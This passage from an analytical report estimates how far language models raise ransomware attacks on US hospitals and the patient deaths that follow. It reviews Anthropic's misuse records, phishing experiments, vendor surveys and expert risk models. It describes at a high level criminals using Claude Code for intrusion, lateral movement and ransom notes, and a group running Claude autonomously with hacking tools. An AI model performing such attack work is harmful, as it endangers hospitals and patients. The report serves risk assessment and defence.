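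In Verizon's analysis, the median attacker sought AI help with 15 techniques, and some sought help with 40 or 50. Nearly all of the techniques were familiar. When attackers used AI to develop malicious software, the median technique was already used by 55 known programs. Fewer than 2.5% of these cases involved a technique used by at most one known program.

Most of these people therefore gained speed or convenience rather than a new kind of attack. That can still add to the risk for hospitals, since old methods work on a hospital with old defences. Guru and colleagues point out that five years ago, using 16 techniques (the median in their set) might have been a sign of a well-funded and experienced group. Technical skill was only weakly related to how much risk an account posed.

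Hughes and colleagues read thousands of posts on cybercrime forums and found that AI had done little for beginners. Both this finding and Anthropic's can be true, because Anthropic's records show what people asked for and what the model produced, but usually not whether an attack succeeded, so a beginner who asked for help with 16 techniques may have failed at all of them.

The records contain much less about phishing than about software. About 69% of the accounts asked for help building attack tools, and 80% used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Requests for help with phishing fell by 8.6% between the first and second halves of the year. Personalised phishing was about as common among the least dangerous accounts as among the most dangerous.

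Criminals may still be using AI to write phishing emails that Guru and colleagues did not count. A request for malicious software is easier to recognise than a request for a polite email about an invoice, because a phishing email without its link can look like any other email. Guru and colleagues also included only accounts whose activity they could describe in enough detail to classify, which probably favours long technical projects over short writing jobs. Anthropic also cannot see criminals who use other companies' models or run an open model on their own computers.

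### Help after the break-in

The more worrying trend in Anthropic's records is in what attackers do once they are inside a network. Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker, the model's contribution and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Requests for help finding user accounts on a victim's network rose by 8.9%, and requests for help copying data out automatically rose by 6.2%.

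Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The score measures how much an account should concern defenders, not how likely an attack is to succeed. Almost all the movement was from low to medium risk. Fewer than 1% of the 793 accounts in Verizon's set were rated high or critical (Munera, 2026, *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR*).

Only 54 of the 832 attackers' accounts (6.5%) used Claude for the hardest part of an intrusion, moving from one computer to another inside a network. A ransomware gang has to do this to get from a billing clerk's account to the patient records. Those 54 accounts had an average risk score of 56, compared with 47 for all accounts. If more criminals start using models this way, deceiving an employee will be more likely to lead to a shutdown, even if phishing emails get no better.

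At least one group has already gone further by having Claude carry out much of an attack on its own. In this espionage campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the group connected Claude to other hacking tools and compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The group used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk accounts used at least as many, but the group's system linked its techniques together without waiting for a person to decide each step. Ransomware gangs may soon do the same, although no account in the set shows a gang doing this to a hospital.

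Verizon concludes that AI currently helps attackers mainly to automate and scale up methods that defenders already know how to detect. It also warned that this assessment might soon be out of date (CGTN, 2026). The account data end in early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos, which later completed a 32-step attack on a simulated network. Anthropic has restricted access to Mythos, but other companies' models have improved too.

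Other AI companies described a similar pattern in 2025. In January, Google reported that attackers using its Gemini models were working more productively but had not developed new abilities. By November, Google had found malicious software that queried a language model while it ran. OpenAI wrote in October that criminals were adding AI to old methods to work faster. All three companies have a commercial interest in showing that their models give criminals few new abilities, but they have also published cases that reflect badly on their own safeguards.

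### A case with health care victims

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month, including health care providers, emergency services and government bodies. The model helped the criminal find weak remote-access systems, break into networks and sort the stolen files. It also helped work out how much each victim might pay and write the ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000.

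Anthropic's account does not mention the criminal deceiving any employee, and the criminal threatened to publish stolen data rather than locking the victims' systems. The case therefore does not count as a hospital shutdown that began with social engineering. It matters because setting ransoms and dealing with victims are part of the work that limits how many organisations a gang can attack. Here, one person did that work for 17 organisations with a model's help.

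No published case seems to connect a hospital shutdown to an AI-written message or an AI phone call. This is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because investigators who find a phishing email can seldom tell whether the sender used AI, and hospitals that face lawsuits have reason to say little about how attackers got in. Without such cases, any estimate of the number of patients harmed this way has to rest on indirect evidence.

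### How much malicious email AI writes

Researchers have tried to get round this problem by examining the emails themselves. In 2025, a team from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email security company Barracuda analysed junk and malicious emails that Barracuda had caught between February 2022 and April 2025. They estimated that by April 2025, AI was writing 51% of the spam but 14% of the emails in business email compromise, a type of fraud in which the sender poses as a boss or supplier, usually to get an employee to make a payment.

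The team trained software to tell AI-written text from human-written text. They assumed that people had written the emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the share of those emails that the software flagged as AI-written was its false alarm rate.

That rate matters because a detector's raw result mixes two kinds of error. Let f be the share of emails that the detector flags, t the share of AI-written emails that it catches, and e the share of human-written emails that it flags by mistake. The true share of AI-written emails is then

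(f − e) ÷ (t − e)

The table applies the formula to raw results of 51% and 14%. The error rates are invented to show how much they matter.

| Detector | True share if it flags 51% | True share if it flags 14% |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 95% of AI emails, 1% false alarms | 53% | 14% |
| Catches 95% of AI emails, 5% false alarms | 51% | 10% |
| Catches 70% of AI emails, 1% false alarms | 72% | 19% |

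False alarms hardly change the figure for spam but could account for much of the smaller figure for fraud. Counting the missed AI emails would raise both figures.

The false alarm rate from 2022 may not hold in 2025, because spammers change their subjects and people's own writing may have come to resemble the output of chatbots they use every day. Many people also draft an email themselves and ask a model to correct it, and it isn't obvious whether to count the result as written by AI. The estimates also leave out emails that got past Barracuda's filters, so the true shares are higher if AI-written emails are better at getting through.

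Even a perfect detector would only show how many emails AI wrote, not how much harm they added. A spammer who used to write 100 emails by hand and now has a model write 51 of them still sends 100 emails. If recipients fall for both kinds equally often, the number of victims stays the same, even if the model writes all 100.

Much of the growth in AI-written spam has little to do with hospital ransomware. Spam includes mass advertising and crude fraud, and few of its senders could carry out an attack on a hospital. In the Braunschweig experiment, a generic email written by AI did no better than one written by a person, so using AI to write generic emails should make little difference.

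The 14% for business email compromise is more relevant, because these messages go to chosen people and depend on a plausible story. In the click experiments, the middle value for an attacker who moves from generic to personalised emails was a 2.5-fold increase in clicks. If AI-written fraud emails succeeded 2.5 times as often as the ones they replaced, and the total number of emails stayed the same, there would be 21% more successful frauds (0.86 + 0.14 × 2.5 = 1.21). The factor of 2.5 is generous, because many of the senders were already writing for one recipient.

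The study also found that the AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than the others, but did not convey more urgency. Attackers seemed to use models to reword the same message, perhaps to see which version worked best. Both findings are consistent with attackers using models to write the same kinds of email more easily. As of April 2025, most people committing the more careful kind of fraud apparently still wrote their own emails, or edited AI drafts enough that they looked human-written.

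### Microsoft's 54%

News articles and security companies often cite much more dramatic figures. One of the best known comes from Microsoft's 2025 *Digital Defense Report*, which gives a click rate of 54% for AI-automated phishing emails and 12% for "standard attempts", and calls this a 4.5-fold increase.

Microsoft's report gives no footnote for these figures. The next footnote, a few sentences later, follows the claim that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. It cites a November 2024 preprint on AI-written spear phishing, an earlier version of the paper by Heiding and colleagues. A reader could easily think Microsoft had measured the figures itself, because the report opens with the company's access to 100 trillion security signals a day and presents the figures in a section on how phishing had changed over the previous year.

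The 54% and 12% match that experiment's results exactly, so they come from 17 clicks by volunteers who had signed up to receive emails, not from Microsoft's customers.

Microsoft's summary of the report, *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks*, says that attackers use AI to automate phishing and scale up social engineering, but it omits the click rates and gives no other measure of the effect.

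The same Microsoft report says that attacks on user accounts rose by 32% in the first half of 2025, but better lures could explain at most about an eighth of that increase. Microsoft suggests that the rise may reflect the use of AI to write convincing lures, yet more than 97% of attacks on accounts were attempts to guess passwords, which involve no lure. If there were 100 attacks before the rise and 132 after it, fewer than four of the 132 were anything other than guessing, compared with an increase of 32.

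### AI in 84% of ransomware attacks

In October 2026, CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) covered a survey by Semperis, a company that sells products for protecting and restoring login systems. Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* (2026) uses stronger wording than the headline, saying that 84% of attacks "weaponized AI in some way".

THE Journal's *Ransomware Attacks Move Beyond Enterprise Systems to Threaten Employees' Families* (2026) breaks the figure down. Of the 1,200 IT and security professionals who took part, 40% reported AI-based attacks, and 44% reported that attackers had manipulated the victim's own AI systems. Manipulation of a victim's AI systems may be a serious problem, but it is a different one from a criminal using a language model to deceive a nurse.

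The 84% is the sum of the two figures, which is correct only if no organisation belonged to both groups. It is also a share of victims, not of attacks. *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees' homes and families* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 69% of the organisations had suffered more than one successful attack in the previous year. An organisation that was attacked twice counts in full even if only one of the attacks involved AI. If every organisation had been attacked twice, and those in the 84% had each faced AI in only one of the two attacks, AI would have played a part in 42% of attacks.

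The remaining 40% still depends on what victims could know. An IT manager whose colleague clicked on a well-written email has no reliable way to tell whether a model wrote it. In experiments, people do badly at this even when told that some of the messages or voices are artificial. After several years of news about AI-powered crime, many victims may assume that a convincing attack must have used AI.

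Some of the survey's other results are hard to believe. To take part, an organisation had to have suffered a ransomware attack that disrupted its business, yet only 42% listed business disruption among the consequences. Respondents also said that in 23% of cases someone had made a false emergency report to send police to an employee or an employee's relative, which would make a rare and dangerous crime common in ransomware attacks. The wording of the questions may explain these results, but they are still a reason not to rely on the survey's AI figures.

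Semperis also changed whom it surveyed, so the 2026 results cannot show a trend from earlier years. Because the survey included only victims, it cannot show whether AI makes an organisation more likely to become one.

Proofpoint's *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026) has the same weakness. In its survey, 65% of ransomware victims said that AI had made the attack more effective, and *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (Palmer, 2026) took its headline from this figure. Victims can't know this, because they didn't see how the same attack would have gone without AI. They are better placed to report how an attack began, and in the survey 47% of incidents began with a malicious link. Proofpoint sells protection against malicious links, but an organisation that traced an attack to a link has at least some evidence for its answer.

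### The withdrawn 80% and IBM's 16%

Researchers at MIT's business school and Safe Security, a company that sells tools for managing cyber risk, reported in a working paper that 80% of ransomware attacks were AI-driven, based on about 2,800 attacks. In late 2025, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont and others pointed out that the paper attributed AI use to gangs without evidence, including groups that had long since stopped operating. MIT took the paper down, but articles and sales presentations that quote the figure are still online.

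IBM's 2025 study of breached organisations gives a much lower figure. Attackers had used AI in 16% of breaches, and AI-written phishing featured in 37% of those, or about 6% of all breaches. These figures come from interviews with people at the organisations, who would have had the same difficulty recognising AI as the victims in the Semperis survey, so they could be too high or too low.

| Source | Figure | What it counts | Basis |
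|---|---|---|---|
| Semperis | 84% | Victims who reported an AI-based attack or the manipulation of their own AI | Survey |
| MIT-linked paper | 80% | Ransomware attacks classed as AI-driven | Withdrawn |
| Proofpoint | 65% | Victims who think AI made the attack more effective | Survey |
| Semperis | 40% | Victims who reported an AI-based attack | Survey |
| IBM, 2025 | 16% | Breaches in which attackers used AI | Interviews |
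| IBM, 2025 | 6% | Breaches that involved AI-written phishing | Derived from interviews |

None of these figures can replace the uplift factor, because the same share of attacks involving AI is compatible with very different uplift factors. Suppose AI really did feature in 40% of ransomware attacks. If those gangs would have succeeded anyway with a stock template, the uplift factor would be 1, meaning AI caused no extra attacks. If none of them could have attacked without AI, then AI would have increased the total number of attacks by 67% (1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.67).

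### The trend in how attacks begin

Phishing was the first step in 16% of breaches in both Verizon's 2025 and 2026 reports. If language models had made phishing much more successful, that share should have risen by now.

If successful phishing had doubled between the two reports and all other break-ins had stayed the same, phishing's share under the entry share formula would have risen from 16% to 0.32 ÷ (0.84 + 0.32), or 28%. A 25% rise in successful phishing would have taken it to about 19%. The latest report covers more than 22,000 breaches, so chance alone would not hide a change of that size.

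The 2026 data also show no sign that attackers were using more passwords stolen through phishing in later attacks. The share of breaches that began with stolen or misused passwords fell to 13%. The year before, these passwords were the most common starting point, ahead of software flaws at 20%. Phishing and passwords together therefore fell from at least 36% of breaches to 29%.

Phishing's share of breaches is a weak test of whether AI has made phishing more common, because the share stays flat if phishing grows at the same rate as other breaches. In Verizon's data, the share of breaches that began with software flaws rose from 20% to 31%, and language models may be partly responsible, since they can help attackers find and exploit flaws. If AI made both phishing and software attacks more common, phishing's share could stay at 16% while the number of phishing victims rose.

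The number of attacks on hospitals that begin with phishing may have grown even if phishing's share of attacks has not. The FBI's ransomware complaints from health care nearly doubled in 2025. If attacks also nearly doubled and the way they began did not change, nearly twice as many would have begun with phishing. Verizon's count of phishing breaches cannot confirm this, because it depends on how many organisations contribute cases. The total number of breaches in Verizon's report rose from about 12,000 to more than 22,000 in a single year, and crime did not grow that fast.

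The comparison also starts too late. Both reports cover periods after the release of ChatGPT, so the first figure already includes any gain that criminals made in 2023. The comparison ends too early to show much about current models, since the latest cases are from November 2025.

More organisations adopt multi-factor login each year, which should reduce phishing's share if nothing else changes. A flat share could therefore mean that better phishing and better defences cancelled each other out, in which case the uplift factor would be above 1.

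Finally, the 16% does not include every kind of deception. TechTarget explains that Verizon counts an attack as phishing when the victim responds to a message, and as pretexting when someone interacts with the victim directly. An AI that calls a help desk or exchanges messages with a billing clerk would therefore raise the pretexting share, not the 16%.

Other sources can be put through the same test. If the share of attacks that begin with deception goes from a to b, deception has grown by

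[b ÷ (1 − b)] ÷ [a ÷ (1 − a)]

relative to all other ways in. A result of 1 means that it grew at the same rate as the rest.

| Source | Earlier share | Later share | Growth relative to other ways in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, 2025 to 2026 reports: phishing | 16% | 16% | 1.0 |
| Microsoft investigations, year to mid-2024 to year to mid-2025: phishing and other social engineering | 16% | 16% | 1.0 |
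| Sophos surveys, 2023 to 2025: malicious emails and phishing | 31% | 37% | 1.3 |
| Sophos surveys, 2025 to 2026: malicious emails and phishing | 37% | 50% | 1.7 |

Between the two years, phishing fell from 8% to 6% of the cases Microsoft investigated, while other social engineering rose from 8% to 10%, so the total stayed at 16%. Elsewhere in the same report, Microsoft says that 28% of breaches began with phishing or social engineering, so the share depends heavily on how it counts. The comparison between the two years is more reliable because the figures come from the same chart.

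Sophos's results are the best evidence in these data that deception has become more successful. Its surveys from 2023 to 2026 imply that deceptive emails grew 2.2 times as much as other ways in. The surveys are also useful because the first mostly covers the time before ChatGPT and all of them cover only ransomware. If AI caused all of the growth and had no effect on other kinds of attack, 2.2 would be an estimate of the uplift factor for deceptive emails.

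AI probably caused only part of it. The answers come from victims, who may have become quicker to blame an email as warnings about AI phishing spread. Investigators' findings can also differ from victims' answers. Sophos (2026) reports that 67% of the causes its investigators found in 661 cases were related to stolen or abused logins, compared with 79% of attacks in its survey of victims. The two groups of cases may differ in other ways, but the gap is a reason not to take the survey's percentages too literally.

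Attackers also found new tricks in these years that do not depend on good writing. The most important was ClickFix, which persuades people to run a harmful command themselves, often as the supposed fix for a computer problem. Its use surged from November 2024, and over the following months Microsoft found it in 47% of the attacks its security experts reported to customers, compared with 35% for ordinary phishing. Some attackers flood a person's inbox with thousands of newsletters, then phone, posing as the IT department, and offer to help. Criminals could have done both without a language model. If such tricks deceived more people, the share of attacks that begin with deception would rise for a reason that has little to do with AI.

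The Verizon and Microsoft trend data up to late 2025 are therefore very hard to reconcile with a sudden fivefold rise in successful phishing across all industries, unless other kinds of attack grew just as fast. A rise of a quarter or a half, built up over several years, could easily go unnoticed in them. Verizon's 2027 report should be the first in the series to cover mostly attacks from 2026, when models could also do far more of the work after a break-in.

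## Combining the numbers into an estimate

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many more attacks on hospitals AI causes. A few estimates exist for cyberattacks in general, though GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* notes that few published models explain how AI's hacking abilities would lead to harm. The most detailed estimates come from nine models by Murray and colleagues, a team led by the AI risk management organisation SaferAI.

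### From test scores to probabilities

Murray and colleagues started each model from a baseline without AI. In their scenario of ransomware against small firms, ten gangs each make 200 attempts a year, 6.4% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million. Multiplying these gives about $102 million in losses a year.

They then asked how each number would change if the gangs had an AI model of a given ability. They measured ability with two tests: Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. They ranked the tasks in each test by difficulty and asked experts how likely an attacker would be to get through a particular step with a model that could solve a given task and every easier one. The answers for several tasks link a test score to a probability.

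Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the inputs for the small-firm scenario. The scenario had ten inputs and five tasks per test, so a full set of answers was 50 best guesses, each with upper and lower limits. The experts discussed their answers and then revised them. The exercise cost $10,000 and took eight weeks, according to SaferAI's summary, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*. To combine the answers, a computer repeatedly picked an expert at random, drew a value for each input from that expert's range, and multiplied the values together.

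For the same scenario, Murray and colleagues also used language models in place of the experts. With the AI of late 2025, 90% of the results for yearly damage were between $9 million and $1.7 billion. When they assumed a model that could solve every task, the most likely result rose from $103 million to $196 million, a small change compared with that range.

### Where the experts disagreed

The human experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of gangs and the damage per attack, and less about the chance that an attack succeeds at each step. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline without AI, and seems to have overlooked the baseline.

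Several disagreements were about how criminals work. Some experts thought AI would bring in few new gangs, because the main obstacle for newcomers is getting an established ransomware group to accept them. One such group, LockBit, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Other experts thought newcomers could work alone, using old, freely available ransomware code. Some expected gangs to attack more often once AI sped up the technical work, while others thought more attacks would attract too much attention.

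They also disagreed about whether a model that is good at hacking would be good at negotiating a ransom. Some raised the possibility of "nastier" ransomware that targets health care and threatens to harm patients, which could make payments much larger.

We can't get a value of m for hospitals from the models. In both ransomware scenarios, the attacker gets in through a flaw in a public website and doesn't have to deceive an employee. Two other scenarios involve phishing, one by an amateur who redirects invoice payments and one by a small group that sells stolen logins. The amateur gained more from the AI of late 2025 than any other attacker in the study, but that estimate came from language models and was based on hacking tests, because Murray and colleagues found no suitable test of social engineering. A score on hacking puzzles is weak evidence of how well a model can write to a billing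 clerk.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested whether language models can stand in for experts in *Scalable Delphi*. Their simulated panels agreed with the human experts on most quantities, and the largest gaps were again in open-ended counts and long extrapolations. They traced one gap in a ransomware study to an ambiguous question, and the estimates became consistent once they reworded it. Ambiguous questions may also cause some of the disagreement among human experts.

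Lorenz and Fritz also had the panels predict how well AI systems would score on hacking tests, where the true score is known. The predictions were usually about five percentage points off, but the panels' stated ranges contained the true score only 39 to 80% of the time, depending on the test. The panels are probably at least as overconfident about crime, where nobody can check the answer.

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) focused on phishing and sketched a network of linked probabilities, in which factors such as the quality of the writing and the strength of the email filter determine whether an employee opens a malicious email. They did not fill in the numbers, and concluded that no standard method yet exists for turning test results into probabilities. They also mention a 2022 model by Lohn and Jackson in which AI matched human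 experts, at a click rate of 30%, only under optimistic assumptions about its abilities. About two years later, AI-written emails matched experts in a small experiment, so earlier modellers may have underestimated the technology.

### Official and expert judgements

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI to improve the methods attackers already use, according to its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025). ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* reports that the NCSC thinks it "highly likely" that this will increase the volume and impact of attacks. In British government assessments, "highly likely" means a probability of 80 to 90%.

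That is the probability of some rise, whatever its size, so m could be 1.05 or 5. In January 2024, the NCSC predicted that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks within two years. Health care ransomware complaints to the FBI nearly doubled in 2025, but nobody knows how much of the increase AI caused.

The NCSC also expects a growing divide between organisations that keep up with AI-enabled threats and those that don't, according to Security On Screen's *UK critical systems at increased risk from ‘digital divide’*. The rise at poorly defended hospitals would then be much larger than an average value of m indicates.

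The forecasters in *UK Ransomware forecasts* also thought AI would probably drive future increases. One mentioned an Amazon security chief's statement that internet attacks of all kinds had risen from about 100 million to 750 million a day within a year. The FBI's count of health care ransomware complaints has at most about doubled in any year since 2021, so a count of all attempts is a very poor guide to the number of hospitals that gangs break into.

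### Choosing a value for m

The table gives a range for each of the three changes that make up m. The first two ranges come from the experiments and cost estimates, and the third is a judgement made for this report.

| Change caused by language models | Low | Middle | High | Section with the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of serious attempts | 1 | 1.3 | 3 | What AI changes in cost and number of attacks |
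| Chance that an attempt deceives someone | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.9 | Whether AI-written emails fool more people; Conversations and phone calls |
| Chance that a deception leads to a shutdown | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | What real attacks show about the use of AI |
| All three multiplied | 1.05 | 1.6 | 8.6 | |

For the second row, suppose that without AI, half of all successful deceptions came from attackers who send templates, and half from skilled writers and callers. With AI, the template senders switch to personalised emails, and each recipient becomes 2.5 times as likely to click. With ten recipients per mailing, that makes at least one click about 1.5 times as likely, midway between the earlier figures of 1.3 and 1.7. The skilled attackers gain nothing, so successful deceptions overall become about 1.25 times as common, the average of 1.5 and 1.

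The low value uses the same method with a multiplier of 1.2 per email. The high value uses 4.5 for the template senders and 1.7 for the skilled attackers, who write to one person at a time.

The middle value in the third row is 1 because few criminals seem to have used models for the hardest work inside a network by early 2026, and defenders have better tools too. The high value allows for stronger models. In the small-firm scenario of Murray and colleagues, the most likely estimate of an attack's chance of success was 1.6% with the AI of late 2025 and 4.4% with a model that solves every test task. The top of the range rose only from 15% to 18%.

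A value of 8.6 would require all three changes to reach their highest values together, and it doesn't fit the records of real attacks. If a third of stolen passwords came from deception, as assumed for s, Sophos's surveys imply that about 40% of attacks began with deception in 2023 and 58% in 2026, so deception roughly doubled relative to other ways in. Verizon found no growth in phishing's share between its last two reports. The middle value of 1.6 lies between no growth and a doubling. The high value of 3 allows for a larger effect from models released since then.

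### The estimate

The rise in the total number of attacks is s × (m − 1).

| Entry share s | m = 1.05 | m = 1.6 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 12% | 40% |
| 40% | 2% | 24% | 80% |
| 60% | 3% | 36% | 120% |

These percentages apply to the number of attacks that would have happened without language models. The estimate of 70 to 115 attacks on US hospitals is for 2025, when criminals already had the models, so it includes any attacks the models caused. If x is the percentage from the table, written as a fraction, the number of extra attacks is

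attacks in 2025 × x ÷ (1 + x)

With 90 attacks and a rise of 24%, this gives 17 extra attacks. The other 73 would have happened anyway.

| | Low | Middle | High | Section with the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry share s | 20% | 40% | 60% | How often hospitals are attacked and how attackers get in |
| Uplift factor m | 1.05 | 1.6 | 3 | The previous table |
| Rise in attacks | 1% | 24% | 120% | |
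| Attacks on US hospitals in 2025 | 70 | 90 | 115 | How often hospitals are attacked and how attackers get in |
| Attacks due to language models | 0.7 | 17 | 63 | |
| Deaths per attack | 0.3 | 2 | 4 | What a ransomware attack does to patients |
| Deaths due to language models | 0.2 | 35 | 250 | |

The middle estimate is 35 extra deaths a year, out of about 180 from all ransomware attacks on US hospitals. This estimate is only illustrative, because the click rates with AI come from university staff and volunteers, and nobody has measured m in a hospital.

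The low and high columns are both very unlikely, because each requires every input to be at the same end of its range. If the four inputs vary independently, a range of about 2 to 110 deaths is more reasonable. This range comes from a standard shortcut for multiplied quantities, which takes the logarithm of the factor by which each input alone changes the estimate, squares these logarithms, adds the squares and takes the square root.

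### What moves the answer most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their middle values.

| Input | Range | Extra deaths at the low end | Extra deaths at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift factor m | 1.05 to 3 | 4 | 80 |
| Deaths per attack | 0.3 to 4 | 5 | 70 |
| Entry share s | 20% to 60% | 19 | 48 |
| Attacks in 2025 | 70 to 115 | 27 | 45 |

The uncertainty about patients is almost as large as the uncertainty about AI. Better experiments on phishing would narrow the range in the first row but not the second. Neprash and colleagues could estimate the rise in deaths only roughly even with data on 148 attacked hospitals, so the range in the second row will probably stay wide until someone studies the attacks since 2021.

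The calculation can also run backwards, from an amount of harm to the m needed to cause it. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) calculates how much AI would have to help criminals to cause an extra $1 billion or $10 billion of damage. For hospitals, with the other inputs at their middle values, one extra death a year requires an m of 1.01, ten require 1.15, and a hundred require 4.1. An effect far too small for any experiment or survey to detect would therefore cause a few deaths a year.

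**Saturation.** The middle estimate assumes that template senders write to ten people. If they wrote to 50, the uplift factor would fall to 1.3 and the extra deaths to 19, and nearly all of the remaining uplift would come from extra attempts. If they wrote to one person each time, m would be 2.3 and there would be about 61 extra deaths.

If half of the extra phishing attacks replaced attacks through software flaws, total attacks would rise by 12% instead of 24%, and the extra deaths would fall to 19. If all of them did, no extra hospitals would be attacked. Sophos's figures are consistent with this, because deception's share would also have risen from 40% to 58% if gangs had attacked the same number of victims and only changed how they got in.

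**Stronger logins.** Suppose that hospitals adopted phishing-resistant logins everywhere and that this stopped half of all successful deceptions, since malicious attachments and calls to the help desk would still work. For every 100 attacks without AI, there are 124 with it in the middle case. The new logins would cut that to 92, fewer than before AI. The share of deceptions that a defence must stop to cancel the effect of AI is

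1 − 1 ÷ m

This is 38% when m is 1.6 and 67% when m is 3. The calculation assumes that gangs don't find another way in, but some would.

**AI-run calls.** The 40% entry share leaves out most attacks that begin with a phone call. If AI tripled the number of successful calls, and pretexting's 6% share in Verizon's data held for hospitals, attacks would increase by 36% instead of 24%, and extra deaths would rise from 35 to 48. A tenfold increase in successful calls would result in 79 extra deaths. Both death estimates are probably too high, because many phone attackers only steal data.

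### If m is close to 1, or close to 9

For m to be close to 1, gangs must already have had more stolen logins than they could use, and personalised emails must do little better than a good template once an attacker writes to several people. The flat phishing shares in Verizon's and Microsoft's data fit this case. The rise in Sophos's surveys would then need another explanation, such as the spread of ClickFix, and the jump in the FBI's complaints would need a cause other than AI-assisted deception.

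For m to be close to 9, far above the result of any click experiment, attempts would have to triple, AI-written emails would have to fool more people than those written by skilled humans, and deceptions would have to be 50% more likely to end in a shutdown. Attacks on hospitals would then be 4.2 times as common as without AI, and 86% of them would begin with deception. No survey up to early 2026 shows figures close to these, so this case could only occur in the future. Each year, there would be about 230 more attacks than the 73 that would happen without AI, and about 460 more deaths.

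Cheaper emails alone could not cause that. Someone would also have to automate the rest of the crime, as the criminal who used Claude to extort 17 organisations partly did, and defenders would have to be slow to respond.

### Assumptions a reader could change

- **Half of successful deceptions without AI came from template senders.** If all of them did, m would be about 2 and the extra deaths about 50. If none did, m would be 1.3 and the extra deaths 19.
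- **An average attack kills two patients.** If deaths per attack have halved since the attacks of 2016 to 2021, the middle estimate is 17.
- **Attackers already made full use of language models in 2025.** If they had hardly begun, the rise of 24% is still to come. That would mean about 22 more attacks a year than in 2025 and 43 more deaths.
- **Attackers and defenders don't react to each other.** A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* objected that the number of attacks could shoot up once they became very profitable, and that victims who lost enough money would improve their defences. The SaferAI team agreed that leaving out such reactions was probably the biggest drawback of its models. The hospital estimate has the same weakness, and the two reactions would push it in opposite directions.
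- **Language models don't help attackers who use other ways in.** They probably do, and the extra attacks would harm patients in the same way.
- **Only deaths inside attacked US hospitals count.** Deaths at neighbouring hospitals, deaths in ambulances and deaths from attacks on suppliers would raise the total, as would deaths in every other country.
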